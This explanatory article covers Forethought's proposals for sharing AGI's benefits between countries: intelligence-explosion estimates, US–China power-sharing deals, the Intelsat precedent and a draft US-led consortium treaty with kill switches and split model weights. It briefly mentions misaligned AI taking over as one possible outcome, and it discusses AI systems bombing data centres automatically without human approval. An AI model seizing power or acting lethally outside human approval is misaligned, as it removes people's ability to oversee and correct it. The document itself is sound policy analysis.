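# Forethought's proposals for sharing the benefits of AGI between countries

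## Forethought and why it fears a race to AGI

Forethought is a small research nonprofit that studies how the world should prepare for very rapid progress in artificial intelligence. Some of its researchers have proposed that the country leading in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, should promise other countries a share of the gains and respect for their sovereignty. A country that expects to lose everything to a rival's AI has strong reasons to hurry, steal or attack, and those reasons are weaker if it expects to end up richer and still independent. The proposals differ in who would make the promise and when. The United States and China might make a deal while neither knows which of them will win, or a US-led consortium might offer terms to the countries outside it.

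### The organisation and its texts

Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024. In its public introduction in March 2025, Forethought said it planned to stay small, with money from two wealthy donors, and to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government rather than work directly with policymakers. It also said it has no party line, so the proposals represent the views of the people who signed them. MacAskill is the main one. According to Forethought, he was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford before joining, and his frequent co-author Fin Moorhouse came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects.

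MacAskill and Moorhouse's long paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) lays the groundwork for Forethought's proposals. In the same month, Forethought published a historical report on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network, as a model for building AGI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) combines that report with six shorter notes, including MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". In March 2026, Forethought published Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, a paper on deals that are only possible before the outcome is known.

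These proposals are tentative. MacAskill opens the main 2026 notes with a warning that they are closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and that they come from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue further. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which contains the consortium plan and a draft treaty, he calls the proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He published it so that a worked-out version would exist if some event suddenly changed political sentiment, which he thinks might happen. Moorhouse also hedges, guessing that deals between major powers are the most promising of the early deals he considers, but also the least tractable. In October and November 2026, Forethought's newsletter ran pieces on extreme concentrations of power, the US lead over China and the bottlenecks to an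 intelligence explosion, but nothing on the consortium.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

In Forethought's 2026 note on the international project, MacAskill defines AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. He points out that some people mean much less by the term. The 2025 Intelsat report's definition covered only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet that definition but fall short of the 2026 one because it lacked good robots.

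Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Forethought thinks it could follow soon after AGI through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does much of the research, so that decades of technological progress happen in years or months. Everything else in the proposals depends on this possibility.

MacAskill and Moorhouse informally measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. They estimate its growth, as of March 2025, by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. (GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, when OpenAI released it in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about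 $0.04.) Together, these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which gives their figure of 600 times faster growth for AI.

That growth rate will matter much more once AI research effort rivals the human total, which the two authors expect within two decades and perhaps well within one. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or about one doubling a year. This allows for ideas getting harder to find as a field matures, and for researchers working in parallel getting in each other's way. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over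 the decade. Even when they raise the requirement tenfold to account for slow laboratory experiments and scarce equipment, the projected growth far exceeds it. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not before 2100, and that it will quite possibly start in the next ten years.

The tenfold step is probably the weakest. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a broad test of language models, which they convert into growth in a workforce of scientists. Answering test questions more cheaply is not the same as doing more research. They concede part of this, noting that even tough benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose a direction and may wait days for an experiment to finish. In the other direction, their 25-fold figure leaves out any gain from making the AI researchers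 smarter rather than more numerous.

A software feedback loop is also possible, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI, without needing more chips. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance or efficiency, and this continues through many doublings. Otherwise, progress jumps and then fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would produce accelerating progress.

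In March 2025 the two authors also reported that the length of the machine-learning tasks that the best models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

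METR had also spent eleven weeks looking for signs of the feedback loop at the AI developer Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times if models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

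Davidson, one of Forethought's founders, took the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. The first stage now looks much stronger to him. He still doubts the second, because labour can grow without a matching increase in computing power for experiments, and a twofold speed-up that didn't hit this limit doesn't show whether it will constrain progress later. He concludes that it "still could go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even without further acceleration, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

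### From the first project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how, if the explosion does come, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

The argument starts with alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. If alignment is achievable, the project has to decide what to align its AGI to. In practice, this means writing a constitution or model specification that sets out how the system should behave. No such document covers every case, so someone has to decide the cases it leaves out and be able to amend it. Giving the project's governing board the final say on both is the obvious arrangement, but it would give the board control over the behaviour of the AGI and any later systems the project builds.

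Next, AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. Unless others quickly restrained it, the project would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the rest of the world. In examples that MacAskill and Hadshar admit are speculative, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or sabotage rival attempts at superintelligence. It might also hand power back, for instance by giving political leaders the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. MacAskill and Hadshar's point is that this would be the project's own choice, so for a time one organisation would decide what happens to everybody else.

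MacAskill and Hadshar say the likelihood of this depends on how fast progress is, how long the rapid phase lasts, and how much the project can do without outside help. Nobody knows these things yet, and they claim only that the evidence does not rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if growth is faster than exponential, an early lead grows proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. For example, if capabilities double every year, a country six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capabilities, and that share stays constant as long as the doubling time does. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lag leaves the country with about 1.6%.

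Of the possible developers, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over once it looks too powerful. No domestic authority could restrain a government project in this way, but foreign countries might still coerce it by threatening war or withholding parts essential for making chips. A consortium of governments would be harder to coerce, because it would have more hard power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

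World government is only one possible outcome. Misaligned AI might take over, or the world might manage an enlightened and coordinated response. The first alternative MacAskill and Hadshar list is "Not much", in which bottlenecks are severe, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects arrive slowly, and governments cope well. Davidson's doubts about computing power are a reason to give this outcome more than a token probability. MacAskill and Hadshar describe their policy conclusions as weakly held, and argue only that the world-government scenario makes certain arrangements more desirable.

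### What a losing country might do

A laggard, meaning a country or coalition behind the leader in developing AGI, could end up permanently subordinate to a world government run by somebody else. That is worse than the usual disappointment of coming second in a technology, and MacAskill and Hadshar expect that countries outside the first project would be more likely to take drastic action to prevent that outcome.

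The least dramatic response is to cut corners on safety. Testing a model properly takes time, and a government that believes it is months from being dominated will be reluctant to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that competition rewards whoever is most willing to take risks and pushes more careful countries to lower their standards to keep up. The leader faces the same pressure. In Forethought's case for an international project, MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. A leader with a rival close behind would risk losing its lead by pausing.

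A rival could also steal the model's weights and so get the model without paying for the years of research behind it. The rival may then build something more advanced with fewer precautions, and two powers would be racing at the frontier where there had been one. This is a form of proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, companies or people.

Finally, a country could attack. MacAskill thinks that some governments might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss a similar, older worry about missile defence, that a state which expects its rival to become invulnerable soon may feel pressure to strike while an attack could still succeed. The leading country may be tempted to attack too. In what political scientists call Thucydides' Trap, a dominant power may go to war when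 it sees that a challenger is about to overtake it.

Any such crisis would also move fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

The size of the danger depends partly on what governments believe. A country that is behind in the race could act on the world-government argument just because it finds the argument plausible, even if the argument is wrong. A government that expects AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet has little reason to bomb a data centre over it. MacAskill thinks American political leaders are more likely to hold something close to this second view, and he says other countries' threats become more plausible if those countries also come to expect an intelligence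 explosion. The danger may therefore be modest now but grow quickly if that expectation spreads.

MacAskill and Hadshar propose making it less bad to lose the race. They want countries outside the project to receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty afterwards, though they are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over the project. Benefit-sharing could include profits, equity, access to models or new resources. The reassurance would come from a non-coercion commitment, a promise not to use a lead in AI against other countries' sovereignty. For the promise to be credible, breaking it must be impossible, or seriously harm the country that breaks it, or at least be detectable in time for others to respond. It would be hard to hold a leader to the promise when it is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.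 But if countries that were behind could be sure of their share and their sovereignty, they would have less reason to skimp on safety, steal the leader's model weights or attack its data centres.

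## A deal to share power before anyone has won

The United States and China do not yet know which of them, if either, will reach superintelligence first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two countries could make a binding agreement while this is still uncertain. Each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both should want this, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of getting everything.

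The country in front has a similar reason to sign. If it has an 80% chance of winning, it can gamble on getting everything or accept a guaranteed 80% share, and the two authors think the guaranteed share is much more desirable when the total is so large. Such a deal could also help slow AI development. A leader with a comfortable lead has room to be careful during the fastest stretch of progress, and the countries behind might agree not to challenge that lead if they trusted the leader to share power and benefits afterwards.

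Countries would have to make this deal before the winner is known, because a country that already has superintelligence has no incentive to give any of it away. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same problem within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later come close to that kind of power will resist any limits on it. Until then, everyone is choosing behind what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "veil of ignorance", a term from political philosophy for not knowing what your own position will be.

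### Does a sure share really beat the gamble?

Whether the countries prefer a deal to a race depends on what they value. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Forethought's, that the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the laggard has 20%, and the winner takes everything. If each country values a share in proportion to the share's size, racing is worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 80%, and as much to the laggard as a guaranteed 20%. Neither then has a reason to prefer a deal that guarantees those shares. The argument for a deal therefore depends on either diminishing returns (the first few percent matter more than the last few) or some downside to racing.

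Diminishing returns change the result considerably. Let the value of a share be ln(1 + 1000 × share), where ln is the natural logarithm. Having everything is then worth about 6.91 and having nothing is worth 0. The leader's gamble is worth 0.8 × 6.91 = 5.53, the same as a sure share of about 25%. The laggard's is worth 1.38, the same as a sure share of about 0.3%. Any split that gives each side more than its minimum is better for both than racing, and that includes nearly every split anyone would propose. So there is no particular reason here to choose 80–20. An American negotiator could offer China only 1%, and China would still do better by accepting.

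With proportional values and a 10% chance that racing ruins both countries, the race is worth 72 points to the leader and 18 to the laggard, which leaves 10 points to divide. That gain is small enough that a little optimism about winning would make a deal impossible. If the leader thinks its chance of winning is 80% and the laggard thinks its own is 40%, they will demand at least 72 and 36 points, a total of more than the 100 available. With logarithmic values and no danger of ruin, the same disagreement hardly matters, because the laggard's minimum only rises to about 1.5%.

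Finally, suppose each government cares only about relative power and racing costs nothing. Any gain for one side is then an equal loss for the other, so no deal can leave both better off than racing would.

Steep diminishing returns seem right for wealth, since a fifth of a post-superintelligence economy could make a country far richer than any country is today. It is less clear that they apply to security. A fifth of the world's power is worth little if whoever holds the rest can take it away, and governments watch the military balance. So the promise about sovereignty probably matters at least as much as the promise about money.

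### Early or never

Moorhouse's 2026 paper for Forethought compares some deals about the world after AGI to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house. Moorhouse thinks these deals, too, will be made before the outcome is known or not at all. Some of his examples are private bets, such as a cautious person giving up part of a possible windfall in return for a guaranteed minimum. Another is an agreement between the United States and China to divide future resources.

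In his model, the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they have, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each country values racing as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Once each country has the minimum it would accept instead of racing, 98% of the total is left as surplus. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus falls to 60%, and at 99% it is about 9%. Both countries prefer an even split to racing as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

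Moorhouse also argues that waiting reduces the expected surplus from a deal, even when one side is already well ahead. Today's best estimate of the odds already includes everything the two sides expect to learn, so they can't predict which way it will move. But a move towards certainty would reduce the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds would increase it. The leader might still want to wait, since delay is likely to weaken its bargaining position less than the laggard's, but the laggard can offer it a larger share to sign now, leaving both better off.

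This assumes that the two countries agree on their odds of winning, and they may not. The same problem comes up with Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In that scenario, China would agree partly because it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power may not believe that it needs an extraordinarily invasive treaty to avoid its downfall. The AI Futures Project replied that if China does catch up, the United States will want a deal more. That seems fair, but it doesn't help if both governments expect to win.

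### The case against locking things in

The usual advice about a possible intelligence explosion is to put off permanent decisions until people understand more. Moorhouse takes this seriously. Societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts or take on debt, because children may not appreciate what they are giving up, and humanity might be in the same position with, say, the resources of the solar system. He worries that people might become wiser and realise that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time, which is different from regretting insurance they never needed.

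He gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government handed every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with the wealth.

Moorhouse suggests guardrails for early deals. Anyone making one might first have to demonstrate that they understand the stakes. A cap could limit their commitment to, for instance, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Courts or AI arbitrators could also void deals on broader grounds than courts accept today, if the deals were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. He doesn't think any of these guardrails is foolproof, but he is confident that allowing some deals with the right guardrails is much better than allowing none.

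These ideas fit individuals better than governments. It is hard to imagine who would set the exam for a superpower, and a winner looking for a way out of its promise would be delighted to find a clause for voiding misconceived deals. The cap works surprisingly well between states, though. Suppose each country promises only that, if it wins, it will hand over a tenth of everything. With the logarithmic values from before and odds of 80 to 20, this modest promise gives the leader about 72% of what it would gain from a sure 80–20 split, and gives the laggard about 94%. Most of the benefit comes from making sure that nobody ends up with nothing. (With proportional values and a costless race, the capped deal is as pointless as the uncapped one.)

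### A convention and a one-month pause

MacAskill has sketched a different arrangement, in which countries would negotiate at the start of the intelligence explosion. They would first agree on a threshold for that start. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and to hold a convention.

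Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. They would have input, but MacAskill expects the United States would still make the decisions, because anything else would be politically infeasible. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, where countries that joined the fight against the Axis could become members of an organisation whose charter the Americans wrote almost entirely. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in the oceans and in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

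The timing is a compromise. If the threshold comes too late, one country may already be far more powerful than all the others. If it comes too early, politicians won't believe that anything unusual is happening, and AI won't yet be good enough to help with the negotiations. By Moorhouse's reasoning, waiting for the threshold wastes some of the surplus. But a government that doesn't expect an intelligence explosion won't give up much to protect itself against losing one. One reader of MacAskill's proposal pointed out that such a government might also make generous promises because it thinks it will never have to keep them.

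An obvious objection is that the front-runner has no reason to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would lower the risk that other countries steal model weights, cut off supplies or attack. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about an intelligence explosion that could undermine their own position at home, and he thinks they act on ideology as well as narrow national interest. The United States would give up little compared with its enormous gains. These arguments are fairly persuasive for a one-month pause if the lead is much longer than that. If the lead is only two or three months, the pause would use up much of it, and MacAskill concedes that his plan might then fail.

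MacAskill's answer to the worry that the United States would soon have all the power, and so could ignore the treaties, is weaker. He says that it might choose to obey them, and that the negotiators could include ways to enforce them, such as an agreement to carry out further AI development through an international collaboration. The first reply is only a hope. The second might work, but it requires the United States to give up sole control of the technology before it has won.

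### Why would a winner keep its promise?

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that making these commitments credible is "very challenging". MacAskill's *How to make the future better* says that people still need to find a way for the US to make credible promises to share benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty. States normally keep treaties partly because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage can ignore both. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Forethought's newsletter summary of Moorhouse's paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

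A promise can be worth accepting even if it might be broken. Suppose the laggard gives up its 20% chance of winning in return for a promised 20% share, and gets nothing if the leader breaks the promise. With the logarithmic values, the laggard should accept if it thinks the leader is at least 26% likely to keep the promise. With proportional values and a 10% chance of ruin from racing, it needs to be at least 90% sure. So an unreliable promise might be enough for a country that mainly fears ending up with nothing, but not for one that thinks it has a reasonable chance of winning and wants as much as possible.

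MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly look to AI itself for a solution. Two countries could build automated militaries that verifiably obey the treaty, or they could leave enforcement to "treaty bots" run by a third party. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* develops a related idea, in which a government's AI agents follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Moorhouse also suggests some stranger options. A country could install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal, or the two powers could jointly build an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either of them.

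This is the best answer on offer, because a winner whose army refuses to break the treaty has to keep its promise. But China would need to be sure that the American systems really did follow the treaty, and that the Americans had no unrestricted systems elsewhere. Moorhouse accepts that this could be hard to verify. The deal also has to be made early, before the technology for enforcing it arrives, so political leaders would be trusting their country's survival to something nobody had tested.

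Verified model specifications might help. If a country publishes its AI's specification, and others can check that the AI follows it, they will have a much better idea of how threatening that AI is. *Law-Following AI 3* similarly argues that because states and companies can only act through their agents, nobody will want to sign an agreement with a party that can't convincingly show that its AI agents will comply. But checking an AI against its specification means solving much of the alignment problem, and then convincing a suspicious rival that you have solved it. The specification also has to stay in force, since a winner that can amend it can remove its promise to share power.

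MacAskill's convention relies on timing instead. It would meet while other countries can still threaten to steal model weights, withhold equipment or even use nuclear weapons. Those threats could get a treaty signed, but they can't keep it in force after they have lost their power, unless the treaty itself preserves them. Moorhouse considers a treaty under which both sides would grow in step and punish small violations before they became large ones. They would monitor each other, much as the parties to nuclear arms treaties did with satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. Such an arrangement works only if no single violation can be decisive, and Moorhouse worries that a country could amass the key technologies in secret.

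Plan A takes mutual vulnerability much further. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if it caught the other cheating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) objects that the victim might not carry out the threat. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return and, in the end, most of its economy. Forethought suggests making the threat credible by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically, without human approval. That would be terrifying if the evidence of cheating were ambiguous, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the evidence would be. Radar can detect a missile launch, but deciding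 whether a rival has started a forbidden intelligence explosion would be more like asking a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

A winner might also keep its promise to the letter and still leave the loser with very little. Earlier legal work on agreements made before advanced AI identified this kind of problem. Their drafters don't know which future will arrive, can't list all the possibilities, and may find the world that does arrive very unfamiliar. For example, the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the first country to grab resources beyond Earth could come to dominate the others without military action and without even making them poorer. A treaty that promised China its borders and a fifth of the world's GDP would not prevent this.

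The legal remedy is for the parties to agree in advance to accept certain later decisions, such as those of an arbitrator who applies agreed standards. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed something similar in a comment on the forum version of Moorhouse's summary, which Moorhouse posted as finm (2026). The two sides would agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. A commenter on the LessWrong version speculated that some agents could skip the advance deal and compensate the losers later, but accepted explicit power-sharing deals as a fallback. Flexibility makes it easier to cope with surprises, but it also gives a powerful winner more room to interpret the deal in its own favour. A fixed minimum share, with an arbitrator to settle the rest, might be a reasonable compromise.

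Other readers wanted a different deal. OscarD, a commenter on the forum version, worried that two blocs dividing up space might threaten or fight each other, and preferred that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, with both countries' values represented in it. Neither country would then depend on the other's generosity after winning, but the two governments would have to trust each other while building it. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence at all until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. That agreement would also avoid relying on a winner's promise, but each country would still need to know that the other wasn't building superintelligence in secret.

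## A US-led consortium modelled on Intelsat

A deal between rivals depends on the winner keeping its promise afterwards, whereas countries that built AGI together would each already have some control over the technology when it arrived. MacAskill proposes a joint project led by the United States and founded with a small group of its allies rather than with China. Countries outside the project would get benefits in return for not competing. He models it on Intelsat because the United States chose to share communications satellite technology in the 1960s despite its commanding lead.

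### How Intelsat worked

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The Americans were behind overall but ahead in communications satellites, and in May Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in the same speech that proposed the moon landing. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. Otherwise the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network for rich countries, which had most of the telephone traffic. The government wanted a system that also reached developing countries, partly to keep them from turning communist. MacAskill and Hadshar recount this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

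Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members put up capital and paid for what they used. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, according to Forethought. New members would dilute everyone's share, but their votes could never total more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%. (The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified intelligence memo, puts the initial American share at 61%. That fits the floor better, since taking 17% off 61% leaves 50.6%, while taking it off 60.1% leaves 49.9%.)

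The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for ever. The treaty text in FCDO (1966) also required the governing committee to seek unanimity before voting, and most decisions were unanimous.

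Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That year its members began negotiating permanent terms. One interviewee told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States", and that the main issue in the talks was whether and how to internationalise it. The new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat. Over the following decades Intelsat lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War the United States also had less reason to support it, and it became a private company in 2001.

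### What carries over to AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat started quickly because so few parties negotiated. The United States avoided the UN, where the Soviet Union might have stalled negotiations and developing countries would have wanted one vote each, and the Europeans bargained as a bloc. Interim terms let the founders postpone their hardest disagreements. Weighted votes kept the Americans in charge, while the extra requirement for important decisions gave their allies some influence.

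The allies had a good reason to accept poor terms at first. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal from the 1969 renegotiation, and they got one. AGI might instead widen the American lead over time, and MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States may then be less willing to trade away its later influence. The allies should also worry about waiting to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Five years is a very long time in an intelligence explosion, and by then the United States might no longer need its partners, who might have nothing left to bargain with.

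MacAskill and Hadshar concede several other differences. AGI would be much more important militarily than communications satellites were. Armed forces could also set up separate classified systems for satellite communications. The United States might be reluctant to share a technology that helps with cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, and its export laws might make sharing difficult even if it were willing. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest keeping the membership small, or giving only the founders full access to the technology.

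Private companies also lead AI development and own almost all the chips, whereas in the 1960s governments did much of the satellite research and the American government had a monopoly on the rockets. So a new consortium would have to bring in expertise that governments mostly lack.

Finally, the United States depends on its allies more than it did in 1964. No other company can currently replace TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands in the chip supply chain. This makes a partnership more valuable to the United States and gives the allies more bargaining power, but it may also slow the talks. The Europeans settled quickly in 1964 partly because they had no realistic prospect of building a rival system.

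### The rival that stayed out

The United States set up Intelsat largely to beat the Soviet Union. According to the CIA memo, the Soviet Union was invited to join in 1964 but would have had 0.5% of the votes. It objected to the weighted voting and to Intelsat's aim of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own Molniya satellites. It also complained that the membership rules shut out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and China.

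Instead of joining Intelsat, the Soviet Union organised Intersputnik, whose members signed the final agreement in November 1971. Each country had one vote, but this gave the others little real power, since only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets. In May 1972 Intersputnik was still testing a prototype satellite and had nine members, all communist, while Intelsat had 83.

Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from setting up a rival system, Intersputnik. Intersputnik progressed slowly, but this isn't evidence that sharing worked, because the Soviet Union was behind technically and, as MacAskill and Hadshar note, had little need for an international network when most of its long-distance communications were domestic.

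Soviet hostility to Intelsat softened. The two superpowers agreed to run their emergency hot line through both Intelsat and Soviet satellites. *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat* describes how the Soviet Union later became a user without owning a share, sent observers to meetings and signed a memorandum on greater use of the network in 1985. By 1989 it had still not joined. This is modest support for offering services to a rival that refuses membership. Intelsat is also good evidence that allies can share a strategically important technology. But the Soviet Union had no reason to fear that telephone satellites would let the United States take over the world, so Intelsat is weak evidence that sharing such a technology calms a frightened rival.

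### The 2026 draft

MacAskill's draft, published by Forethought, suggests nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei". Excluding Taiwan is a large concession, given how much the project would depend on Taiwanese chips.

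The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of less than 2% each. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning non-members that do no unapproved large-scale training and don't attack members. Half of this would be split equally between those countries and half in proportion to population. The consortium would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and companies to pay for successive training runs.

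The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and its members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. MacAskill concedes that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project slow down at the dangerous points. The opportunity may not last, because on the trends he cites, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may be unwilling to spend that much, let alone ten times as much.

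### Who would win the votes

A project with nine governments in charge could easily become slow and bureaucratic. To avoid this, MacAskill proposes letting the United States make most decisions and giving the others influence over only a few. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include limits on the AI's constitution, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which non-members are in good standing, and changes to the treaty.

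The following calculations use MacAskill's percentages but are not his. The United States and the other founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds, or about 31% of the 48 points held by everyone else. In the original Intelsat, it needed a similar share, 12.5 of about 39 points, or 32%.

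However, companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted votes without them, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to win a major vote alone. It might start with this majority, since nobody would have bought any of the 23% yet. The countries in good standing, which are allotted 10%, may have no votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. In that case, the American share would be even higher.

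| Who has votes | US share of votes | Can the US win a major vote alone? |
|---|---:|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that bought the 23% | 52.0% | No |
| Founders and countries that bought the 23% | 57.8% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 77.6% | Yes |

The main text of the proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, that means six, so any four, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block one. This would be a serious check on American power, but the voting clause of the draft treaty leaves it out. The omission may be a slip, but if companies held the 23%, this rule would be the only part of the voting system that restrained the United States. Without it, the United States could release the model weights, declare a country not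 in good standing, or amend the treaty without the support of a single ally.

### Kill switches and divided weights

The United States could ignore the voting rules, so the draft also includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, to use if, for instance, the United States seized full control after creating AGI. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

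A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this. The secret could be the key that decrypts the weights. A computer creates a polynomial whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder one other point on the curve. If the polynomial has degree five, any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points give no information about the key because every possible key still fits them.

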